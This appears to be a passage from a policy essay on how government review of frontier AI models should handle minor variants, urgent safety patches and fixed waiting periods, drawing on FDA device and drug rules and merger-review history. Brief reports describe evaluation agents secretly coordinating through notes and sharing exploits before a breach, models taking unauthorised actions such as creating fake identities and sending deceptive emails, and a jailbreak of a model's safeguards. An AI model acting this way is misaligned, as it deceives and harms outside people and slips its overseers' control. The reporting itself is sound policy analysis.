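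A developer whose model meets the test for a risk does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If the model meets the test for every risk, the developer can also skip the report updates that its most capable models otherwise need every six months. The developer still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office, so the clause works more like a fast track than a class exemption.

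The chapter treats changes to a model already on sale more strictly. If a deliberate change materially undermines the earlier case for the model's safety, the developer must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change. Its examples of relevant changes include further training, access to additional tools and more computing power for each answer. The last two can make a model more dangerous without altering its weights, so an exemption based only on whether a model had been retrained would not account for them.

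### The companies' own thresholds

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a new comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. It defined this numerically, as either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under the second condition, a long enough series of small updates would trigger a new assessment even if no single update mattered.

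Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around periodic risk reports. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the risks have changed if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the previous report. The test still compares the new model with models that Anthropic has reported on, but an outsider can no longer use arithmetic to check whether a model meets the threshold.

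The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. It also covers major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant features. The FRONTIER Act's examples of a substantial modification are nearly the same. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

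A government could adopt these thresholds, but the companies chose them to decide when to repeat their own tests. If the thresholds also determined which models the government saw, the companies would have a conflict of interest in applying them.

### How medical devices change after clearance

US regulators have dealt with this problem in medical devices for decades. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker of a moderate-risk device can usually sell it without proving from scratch that it is safe and effective. Instead, the maker notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before it plans to start selling, and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.

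The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker has to wait for the FDA's decision, however long it takes. High-risk devices normally need premarket approval, a much more demanding process that usually involves clinical trials.

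A company that modifies its own cleared device has easier options. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company needs a new clearance, but it can often use a Special 510(k), a fast track for changes it can check with well-established methods and report in summary form. The FDA aims to decide these within 30 days, compared with 90 for an ordinary 510(k). If the change could not have a significant effect, the company records its reasoning in its own files and notifies no one. This class exemption closely resembles the developer-written tests in the state AI laws.

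Neither option suits software that its manufacturer retrains every few weeks. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA express authority to approve predetermined change control plans. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

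Suppose a company sells a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, provided the program still catches at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company could release a retrained version as soon as it passed this test, but could not extend the program to children, because the plan does not cover them.

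An AI developer could file a similar plan during the hold on its flagship model. The plan might cover smaller versions, cheaper versions and retraining for particular languages, and list the tests that each must pass. This would avoid the main weakness of a general exemption, because an official would have examined the actual model and agreed to the permitted changes. Reviewers would do this work once, while they were already examining the model.

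Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a stroke detector, which has one intended use and whose maker can test most of what matters about it. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer does not intend the dangerous ones. The plan's tests would have to cover dangers that an update was never meant to affect. For example, they would have to check whether retraining for legal work had weakened the model's refusals about explosives.

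### Small steps that add up

The main objection to exempting minor variants is that small changes from one variant to the next can add up to a large one. The best-known example from medical devices is the ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moved against a metal cup, sold by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) process without requiring a clinical trial.

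*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the equivalence claims behind the implant's clearance through a chain of 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. The claims at each link did not show that the final combination of parts would work in a patient.

It often did not. The metal surfaces shed particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR implants in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. Registry data from England and Wales showed that about 13 per cent of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years. In 2016 the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

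One bad implant does not show that equivalence is a poor test in general. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, looked at all 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought involved a risk of serious harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71 per cent) had come through the 510(k) process and 21 (19 per cent) through premarket approval. The researchers concluded that the FDA was using 510(k) to clear devices that needed stricter review.

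The study establishes that the lighter 510(k) route let through dozens of devices that could kill people. It doesn't show that a 510(k) device was more likely to fail, because far more devices take that route. The Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, counted about 12,000 510(k) clearances from 2003 to 2007, against 217 original applications for premarket approval, the stricter review. Clearances therefore outnumbered those applications by more than fifty to one, while recalls of 510(k) devices outnumbered recalls of devices that went through the stricter review by only about four to one. Per device, recalls may well have been more common after the stricter review, but that comparison is also unfair, because the stricter review handles the riskiest devices.

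The Institute of Medicine (2011) made a more basic criticism in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, a report commissioned by the FDA. When the system began in 1976, devices already on the market could serve as predicates although the FDA had never systematically assessed their safety and effectiveness. Equivalence to such a device shows only that the new one is about as good as a device the FDA never systematically assessed. The institute recommended replacing the 510(k) process, though it did not claim that devices on the market were generally unsafe. The FDA declined to abandon the process.

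The EU chapter has a similar gap. A model on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without the full assessment if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The gap matters less each year, because a frontier developer's new models soon score higher than its old ones and so fail the comparison. But a US exemption that accepted any model already on sale as a reference would repeat the mistake of 1976.

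### What happened when Congress exempted smaller mergers

Unlike the device record, which concerns variants that regulators saw, merger control provides evidence about releases that they no longer see. In February 2001, the reporting threshold rose to $50 million, which exempted a category of deals from both the notice and the waiting period. Reported transactions fell from 4,926 in fiscal 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, although the end of the stock market boom accounts for part of the drop.

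*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) studied the effects by comparing deals that the change exempted with larger deals that companies still had to report, before and after 2001. Within each group, it separated mergers between companies in the same industry, which are the most likely to reduce competition, from other mergers. A general rise or fall in merger activity would have affected both groups, so a shift in only the newly exempt deals probably came from the exemption.

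Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, with no similar drop for the larger deals. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among the exempt deals, but not among the larger ones. Wollmann concluded that companies were responding to the loss of scrutiny. Each deal was small, but together they could concentrate an industry as much as one large merger that the agencies would have challenged.

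The rise in mergers within the same industry does not prove that customers were worse off, because the merging companies do not always compete. Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020), found that the agencies stopped nearly all the reportable purchases that would have created local monopolies but hardly any of the exempt ones, and that patients' outcomes worsened after the exempt purchases.

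The agencies could still sue over an exempt merger, but they no longer received notice of it. AI developers usually announce new models, so an exempt variant would be easier to notice than the purchase of a clinic. But they don't always announce retrained versions of existing models, and their announcements seldom contain what an examiner would want to know. An AI exemption could therefore remove the waiting period but still require notice.

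The study also suggests that developers would adapt to an exemption. A company planning one large upgrade could split it into several small ones, each within the limit. This would not require bad faith, because frequent small updates are already a normal way to improve software.

### Measuring from the last full review

The usual reply to the objection about small steps is to compare each variant with the last fully reviewed model and limit the total change. In an example with invented figures, a government has reviewed a model that completes 40 of 100 simulated break-ins to computer systems and whose safeguards block 98 per cent of requests for help with an attack. Its rule exempts any version that completes at most five more break-ins than the version before it and whose block rate is at most one percentage point lower.

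| Version | Break-ins completed | Requests blocked | Change from previous version | Change from reviewed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed model | 40 | 98% | – | – |
| 1 | 44 | 97% | +4, −1 point | +4, −1 point |
| 2 | 48 | 96% | +4, −1 point | +8, −2 points |
| 3 | 52 | 95% | +4, −1 point | +12, −3 points |
| 4 | 57 | 94% | +5, −1 point | +17, −4 points |
| 5 | 61 | 93% | +4, −1 point | +21, −5 points |

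All five versions pass. An attack succeeds only if the attacker gets past the safeguards and the model then completes the break-in. If those two chances are independent, 0.8 per cent of attempts succeed with the reviewed model (2 per cent of 40 per cent) and 4.3 per cent with version 5 (7 per cent of 61 per cent). The success rate has risen more than fivefold, and no examiner has looked at the model since the start.

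Now suppose the rule compares every version with the reviewed model, and allows up to ten more break-ins and a three-point drop in blocking. Versions 1 and 2 are still exempt. Version 3 completes twelve more break-ins than the reviewed model, so it needs a full review. If it passes, it becomes the new reference. Version 4 then completes five more break-ins than the new reference and version 5 completes nine more, and both are exempt. The government carries out one further full review instead of five, so the exemption still saves most of the work.

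However, the limits have to match the danger. Version 2 passes the stricter rule even though 1.9 per cent of attempts succeed, more than twice the original share. Separate limits on capability and safeguards allow this because the two changes multiply, whereas a limit on the combined figure would have ruled it out.

The FDA already asks device makers for this kind of comparison. In its 2017 guidance on changes to existing devices, it tells them to compare each modified version with the most recently cleared one and to consider the cumulative effect of all changes since. But a new 510(k) clearance resets the starting point, and that clearance may itself rest on equivalence to an earlier device. The change control law is stricter. When another device relies on one with an approved plan, the FDA compares it with the originally cleared version of the older device, not with a version the maker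 has since modified. An AI rule could likewise allow a model to become the new reference only after a full review.

A limit on total change covers only what the tests measure. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, and a version can match the reference on every listed test but behave differently in ways the tests don't cover. Users also find new ways around safeguards and examiners develop better tests, so a year-old review may no longer describe the risks of even the model it covered. One remedy, based on Anthropic's old six-month condition, is to let the exemption expire after a fixed time, however little the model has changed.

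Someone also has to keep a running total of the changes across variants. If only the developer does so, the government has to rely on the developer to report when a series of variants has gone too far. A short notice with each exempt release, comparing its test results with the reference model's, would let officials add up the changes themselves and occasionally call in a version for a full review. The developer would not have to wait for a reply.

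## The case for releasing urgent safety patches at once

A hold on a new model keeps a possible danger away from the public, but a hold on a safety patch leaves the public exposed to a dangerous model that is already in use. If criminals have found a way to make a released model write working malware, a thirty-day hold on the fix lets them keep doing so for thirty more days.

Patches can also go wrong, so the case for releasing them at once is strongest for the kinds that seldom fail and whose failures somebody would notice quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw allows ten harmful uses a day and a patch would stop nine of them. A thirty-day review then permits 270 harmful uses that the patch would have prevented. Suppose also that one patch in ten opens a new gap that allows 40 harmful uses a day, and that the review would always catch it. If the developer releases every patch at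 once and corrects the bad ones after five days, bad patches cause an average of 20 harmful uses per patch released (a tenth of 200), so immediate release is far better. If a bad patch instead allows 100 a day and nobody notices for thirty days, the average is 300, and waiting is slightly better.

The US government may not intend to hold patches at all. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, as writing that under Executive Order 14409 the government would review only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not "incremental version numbers of existing models". Most patches would then fall outside the review, but this reading comes from a social media post, and the order itself has no such exception. A licensing law that counted every update as a new model would also cover patches.

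### What can happen while a fix waits

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by most of the world's websites, were preparing fixes for two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to run code on a web server without logging in. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details leaked a day before the planned announcement.

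Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit two critical PHP flaws four days before the fixes shipped on 21 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026) found in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the release.

The PHP episode shows how little time a developer may have to release fixes, though it is not evidence about holds themselves, because no government was holding the fixes. A thirty-day review starting on 21 October would have kept the fixes from website owners until 20 November, with the flaws public throughout. It would also have meant telling more people about the flaws beforehand, which makes a leak more likely.

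The flaws had become more dangerous without any change to PHP. In *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, Tredger (2026) quotes a BBC correspondent who said researchers had suspected a weakness in 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it until they used AI models. A flaw in an AI model's safeguards that examiners had judged too hard to exploit could become more dangerous in the same way. A rule on urgent patches should therefore depend on how dangerous a flaw is now, even if examiners knew about it when they cleared the model.

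The developer of a hosted AI model can patch it for every user at once, whereas PHP's developers could only publish fixes for website owners to install. InfoQ described operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it was installed. An immediate release therefore protects people sooner than it would with most software, though a faulty patch also reaches everyone immediately.

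The argument is weaker for open models, because someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a patch that would stop them. A quick release still helps businesses that run the model honestly and want to keep attackers from manipulating it.

### What an AI patch can change

A developer can repair a released model by returning to an earlier version, tightening the safeguards, editing the model's instructions or retraining it. Some of these repairs are much more likely than others to create a new danger.

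When a model misbehaves, the developer can return to an earlier version whose behaviour it already knows, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. If examiners reviewed the earlier version, they have in effect already reviewed the patch. However, old faults may come back, and returning to a version with a weaker filter would not be a safety patch.

Tightening safeguards means blocking more requests, refusing more often or limiting who may use a feature. A stricter filter around the model adds no capability because it doesn't change the weights. The more likely problem is that it will block people with good reasons for asking, such as a nurse who needs to know how much of a drug is fatal. That can do real harm, but it rarely gives an attacker anything new.

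The effects of editing instructions are harder to predict. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, which is text the developer writes and the model processes before each conversation. Changing a sentence in it takes minutes and involves no training, but can affect answers on any subject.

Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows the harm a deployed model can do before it is fixed. On 8 July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that new instructions told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. That day Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the behaviour to a code update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had unexpectedly restored discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok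 team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company then removed the old code.

The harmful update of 7 July was made quickly and was live for 16 hours before another quick change ended the harm. A review might have caught the update, which was an ordinary change rather than an emergency repair. The incident is therefore a reason to test instruction changes before release, but not a reason to delay removing a bad one. A 30-day hold on the removal would have lasted 45 times as long as the update was live.

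The discarded instructions also complicate the claim that returning to an earlier version is safe. xAI had changed the rest of the system since discarding them, so the combination was new. A developer returning to an earlier version should restore the whole system it previously ran, including the filters and instructions, because restoring only one part creates a combination that nobody has tested.

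xAI needed more than one attempt to get its new instructions right. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows such changes, described a line added to stop the newer Grok 4 from giving its surname as Hitler. It told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and xAI later added the words "even when asked". Because instructions are so easy to correct, they suit emergencies. But a developer that releases a new instruction in a hurry should expect to find problems with it, and should keep testing after the release.

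Retraining carries the most risk because it can alter behaviour that nobody was trying to change, which also complicates the exemption of minor variants. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents may become more likely to help with a cyberattack. A retrained model therefore needs wider testing, even when the only purpose of the retraining was safety.

A change that loosens safeguards should not count as a patch, even if it corrects a real fault. Relaxing a filter that blocks too many medical questions might help patients, but it might also let through requests the filter was meant to stop. Such a change should go through an ordinary review or a fast track. The drawback is that a developer could then overtighten a filter in an afternoon and need weeks to correct it.

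### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 tested another way to handle a live danger, which is to withdraw the model until there is a fix. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

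Amazon researchers then found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

The repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic trained it to recognise the reported technique and says it blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The patch therefore tightened the safeguards without retraining Fable 5 itself. However, the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic plans to refine it, which will probably mean loosening it in places.

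CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI also thought this of the old safeguards, the gap was presumably narrow.

On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first because officials could choose who used it.

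*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the letter ending the controls set conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These conditions mostly concern future conduct, so officials were evidently deciding more than whether the classifier worked. Anthropic's account gives no date for the classifier's completion, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the 18 days were spent building it, testing it or negotiating.

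While the models were off, nobody could exploit the flaw or use the models for defence. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in getting the models back, but their point about defenders does not depend on that interest.

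The two sides also disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Anthropic argued that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report. If that is right, the danger hardly justified an emergency patch, let alone a shutdown. But officials had to act before those results existed, and they could not rule out that the same technique would reveal something worse.

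Taking a model offline is a reasonable stopgap when the developer has no fix. Once a fix is ready, keeping the model offline for a full review makes less sense if the patch only tightens a filter, since CAISI can test the filter after the model returns. A strict rule might also discourage companies from reporting flaws, because a company that reported one would have to either leave it open for thirty days or switch off its main product.

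### Release first, review later in medicine

Drug regulation has a procedure for this problem. A US drug company that wants to change an approved product usually sends the FDA a supplement, a request describing the change. Major changes need approval in advance. For moderate changes, the company may start distributing the changed product 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement, unless the agency objects. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, the current text of section 314.70 of the drug rules, lets some changes take effect as soon as the FDA receives the supplement, which the company marks "Changes Being Effected".

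A company can use this quickest route to add or strengthen a warning based on new information. The route also covers instructions that make a drug safer to use, and the removal of false or unsupported claims about what the drug does. If new reports show that a blood-pressure drug can damage the liver, for example, the company can send the FDA a supplement with a stronger warning and start using that warning when the FDA receives it. If a later study is reassuring and the company wants to weaken the warning, it has to wait for approval.

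The rule treats changes that strengthen a warning differently from changes that weaken one, and an AI rule could similarly let developers tighten safeguards immediately but not loosen them. However, most changes to the summary at the top of a modern prescription label still need approval first, even if they add a warning. A company can ask for a faster review of any change that must wait, either for public health reasons or because delay would cause the company extraordinary hardship.

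The FDA still reviews the supplement after the change takes effect, and may reject it. The section expressly allows the agency to order a company to stop distributing a product after a rejection, but this power is worded for manufacturing changes. An AI rule would need to state more clearly that the regulator can order a developer to undo a patch.

Medical devices provide a closer comparison because many of them run on software. FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) advises that the agency typically does not need to review routine security patches in advance. The manufacturer must still test that the patch works and does not create other risks. If the patch might significantly affect something else about the device, the manufacturer must consider whether it needs a new clearance.

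When a flaw leaves patients at an unacceptable risk, the guidance says the manufacturer should tell its customers within 30 days of learning of the flaw, with a plan and any temporary protection, and should distribute a tested fix within 60 days. The temporary protection must not add more risk than the flaw did. A company that meets both deadlines does not have to file the usual report to the FDA, provided that nobody is known to have been seriously hurt and that it shares information through an industry security group. If the company leaves the flaw unrepaired, the FDA may treat the device as illegal. AI developers can work faster, so their deadlines should be shorter but could have the same structure.

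Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a change is unlikely to need a new clearance if it is made solely to strengthen cybersecurity and affects nothing else, or if it only returns the software to the specifications the FDA last cleared. For AI patches, these correspond roughly to tightening a filter and going back to a reviewed version.

Under the same guidance, however, manufacturers probably do need a new clearance if they change a device to significantly affect its safety, for instance to reduce a known risk. The test is whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, including by improving them. A company that rewrote the dosing software in an insulin pump to prevent overdoses would normally have to wait for clearance, even though patients might be in danger meanwhile. Medicine is therefore not a precedent for releasing every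 safety improvement at once, and retraining a model looks more like rewriting the dosing software than like closing a security hole.

Both guidance documents are non-binding and depend on rules that already require manufacturers to test and record every change. Few AI developers work under comparable rules. Before clearance, makers of connected devices must also explain how they will watch for flaws and when they will release patches, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. An AI developer could supply such a plan during the hold on its flagship model, perhaps as part of a change control plan.

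### How to keep the exception narrow

If urgent patches can skip a hold, developers have a reason to call their releases urgent. A company could add a new coding feature to a filter repair, or describe a general upgrade as a safety improvement because the new model refuses more reliably. It might also release models before they are ready, expecting to fix them afterwards without a wait.

To prevent bundling, the rule could cover only changes that do nothing except reduce a known danger in a released model. When a release mixes changes that need review with changes that don't, FDA lets the manufacturer make the exempt changes immediately if it can separate them from the rest. An AI developer could likewise release the stricter filter today and leave the coding feature in the queue. If it could not separate them, it would have to find another temporary fix.

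The FDA tightened its own exception for similar reasons in 2008. It limited immediate label changes to those that reflect newly acquired information, and required sufficient evidence that a drug causes a harm before a company adds a warning about it (Federal Register, 2008). A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to release a model with a known flaw and rely on an emergency patch. But refusing the patch would punish users for the developer's behaviour. It would be better to allow the patch and fine the developer for hiding the flaw.

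Urgency also has to be defined. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft would score a jailbreak on what an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A technique that works the first time, helps with many attacks and is circulating online would score high on most of these, while one that takes an expert days and gives results available from a free model would score low. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

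The companies drafting this scale would also use it, so examiners should check the scores afterwards. Examiners should also expect some serious flaws to fall outside the emergency category. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that, days after the PHP fixes, researchers revealed another major flaw that could let attackers run code, and that it did not get an emergency patch.

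Immediate notice would make later review possible. When a developer releases an urgent patch, it could send the government a description of the danger, a list of everything it changed, and test results from before and after. Examiners could then have a fixed time, perhaps ten days, to confirm that the developer had described the change accurately. Anthropic has already offered to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing.

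A developer that claims urgency also has to admit that its released model is dangerous. After what happened to Anthropic in June, few companies would admit this lightly, which limits false claims of urgency. But the same reluctance could keep companies quiet about real flaws. The FDA relaxes a reporting duty for device manufacturers that repair flaws quickly and share what they know. To encourage disclosure, a government could similarly promise not to restrict a model solely because its developer had reported a flaw and supplied a working patch.

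Reversing a bad patch may reopen the original gap, so examiners would need the power to order a stricter filter or limit access to vetted users while the developer worked on a new patch. The developer should keep the last reviewed version ready to run, with its filters and instructions intact.

Some dangers can be removed only by retraining the model. The device guidance recommends temporary protection first and a permanent repair later for a similar problem. An AI developer could block the dangerous requests with a crude filter on the day it learned of the problem, then send the retrained model through a fast track. Once that model cleared, the developer could ask to relax the filter.

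## The case for making every release wait the full period

Any early exit requires somebody to decide which releases qualify. An examiner has to judge that a model is low-risk, or check that an update is minor or a patch is urgent. Making every release wait the full period removes these decisions, and with them the risk that someone makes them carelessly or as a favour.

Critics of the federal AI framework have mostly asked for published rules rather than a uniform wait, so the argument for one has to come largely from merger control. In February 2021 the FTC and the Justice Department stopped granting early termination, and did not resume for four years.

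### Overloaded reviewers, lobbying and late doubts

Examiners with several models to test need to be free to start with the most worrying one. Suppose three developers submit models on the same day, and one team has 30 days to test them all. The team expects two of the models to need five days each and the third to need 20, but the third turns out to need 26. The team will be six days short whatever order it chooses, and if it started with the easy models because their developers were pressing for an early answer, the hard one will get too little testing. A fixed wait doesn't give the team more time, but it removes a reason to test the easy models first.

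Requests for speed also take up staff time. In March 2020, with the pandemic straining its merger staff, the Federal Trade Commission warned that reviews would slow down if staff had to spend more time with companies and their lawyers. It told lawyers not to call to argue for early termination, according to *Antitrust* (2020), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog.

AI developers have at least as much reason to lobby. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington while officials considered GPT-5.6, and a small company might not be able to afford to do the same. Under a fixed wait, such experts could still answer questions, but they could not bring the release date forward. However, some developers would lobby to avoid the hold altogether, by persuading the National Security Agency that their model was not a covered frontier model. Such a decision would be worth more to them if nobody could leave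 the hold early.

A fixed wait also leaves time for doubts to arise after the planned tests end. The FTC's 2020 promise to resolve doubts against early termination covers only doubts that staff already have when they decide. Some AI behaviour takes a while to appear. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes how OpenAI traced a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to agents it was using to evaluate an unreleased model. In early May the agents began leaving notes for one another in a software repository. Over time the notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Examiners who stopped after nine days might have seen only a few odd notes.

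Nolan also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. The US government had lifted its last controls on Mythos 5 on 30 June. The findings show that new tests can reveal unexpected behaviour after another government has lifted its controls on a model. They do not show that US officials were wrong to lift the controls, because the institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

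A longer hold helps only if someone keeps testing the model, and examiners who have finished their tests may move on to another one. Outsiders can't do that testing, because the federal framework reportedly keeps models in high-security environments during the review. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its public release. A longer hold would have delayed that discovery unless the government had given such researchers access.

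### The two-week pause of 2020

Pauses in early termination used to be rare and came mostly during government shutdowns, according to JD Supra's *FTC and DOJ Temporarily Suspend Grants* (2021). Because of the pandemic, the Federal Trade Commission announced on 13 March 2020 that it was moving merger filings to a temporary electronic system and would grant no early terminations while that system was in place.

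The pause ended sooner than this implied. The agencies resumed grants on 30 March, while the temporary system was still running, because they were satisfied with it. The Federal Trade Commission warned that it would grant fewer requests than usual and take longer to do so. But the pace afterwards looked much the same as before, according to Cooley's *HSR Headwinds* (2021), and the share of requests granted over the whole fiscal year was normal.

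### The "brief" suspension of 2021

The FTC, with the Justice Department's support, announced the suspension of early termination on 4 February 2021, 15 days into Joe Biden's presidency. Grants had almost stopped by then. Cooley counted one in the previous two weeks.

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the FTC's acting chair, cited a record volume of filings, a change of leadership and the pandemic as reasons for the suspension. The law gave the agencies 30 days, and "we will presume we need those 30 days", she said in the FTC's announcement. During the suspension, the agencies would review how they granted early termination. They expected it to be brief and mentioned the 2020 pause as a similar case, but they set no end date or condition for ending it.

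Two Republican commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, objected the same day. In a joint statement quoted by the American Action Forum, they wrote that the agencies had never before suspended early termination because of a change of leadership or a rise in filings. They added that staff had kept processing requests when filings in November 2020 doubled from a year earlier, and that the new electronic system had run smoothly for ten months. They also noted that early termination had continued after the attacks of September 2001 and during the 2008 financial crisis, according to Winston & Strawn's *Early Termination of HSR Waiting Period Temporarily Suspended* (2021).

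They also objected to the trade-off, arguing that the fear of releasing one harmful deal early should not delay thousands of harmless ones, and that the delay could hurt employees, small businesses and firms in financial trouble. Phillips later added that timing was crucial in mergers, including for the small businesses involved in many of these deals, as Communications Daily's *Phillips, Wilson Push Back on Slaughter’s Early Termination Suspension* (2021) reported.

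Slaughter's argument about volume looked stronger as the year went on. Companies reported 3,520 transactions in fiscal 2021, more than twice as many as the year before. The comparison with 1998 is rough, because staffing and the typical deal had changed since then, but companies reported even more transactions that year and the agencies still granted most requests for early termination.

The suspension lasted four years. In February 2022, Peay (2022) wrote in *One year later, suspension of early terminations continues* that there was "no end in sight". The table shows official figures from the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. It assigns each request to the year of the merger filing, and the last column gives second requests as a share of the deals in which the agencies could have issued one.

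| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Early termination requested | Granted | Second requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,520 | 2,124 | 417 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 1,345 | 5 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 780 | 0 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 858 | 3 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 911 | 265 | 2.1% |

By fiscal 2023 the original reasons had largely gone. Companies were reporting fewer deals than in 2019, and the administration had changed two years earlier, but the agencies granted none of that year's 780 requests. The share of deals worth at least $1 billion had risen from 13 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent, so the average review may have taken more work. That could justify fewer grants, but it hardly explains why none of the 780 deals was simple enough to clear early.

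An AI rule could allow a similar pause for an overloaded office without letting it last for years. The pause could end after, say, 60 days unless officials published a new reason to continue it.

### The return in 2025

The suspension of early termination ended on 10 February 2025, when a new merger filing form took effect. The form was the biggest revision in nearly four decades. The FTC had announced this timing when it adopted the form in 2024, according to Winston & Strawn's *New Year, New HSR*.

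The new form required companies to submit more documents and descriptions at the start. The Department of Justice expected this to speed up decisions, and said the form complemented the return of early termination. Under the old form, the agencies had often needed to ask third parties, many of them small businesses, for missing information. The same reasoning would favour making a certified file a condition of early exit from an AI hold.

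Grants resumed slowly, with 265 in the rest of the fiscal year compared with roughly 1,100 to 1,200 a year from 2016 to 2019, according to Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026). American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026) put the share of requests granted at 29 per cent, down from 73 to 81 per cent before the suspension.

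That 29 per cent is misleadingly low because it includes requests made before the suspension ended. Companies reported 1,035 deals from March to September 2025. If they requested early termination in 45 per cent of them, the average for the year, they made about 470 requests, and the 265 grants would be a little over half of those. The true share was lower if companies made requests more often once they had a chance of success. By either measure, the agencies had not returned to their old practice, although FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the commission did not want to be "even a speed bump" for deals that raised no concerns.

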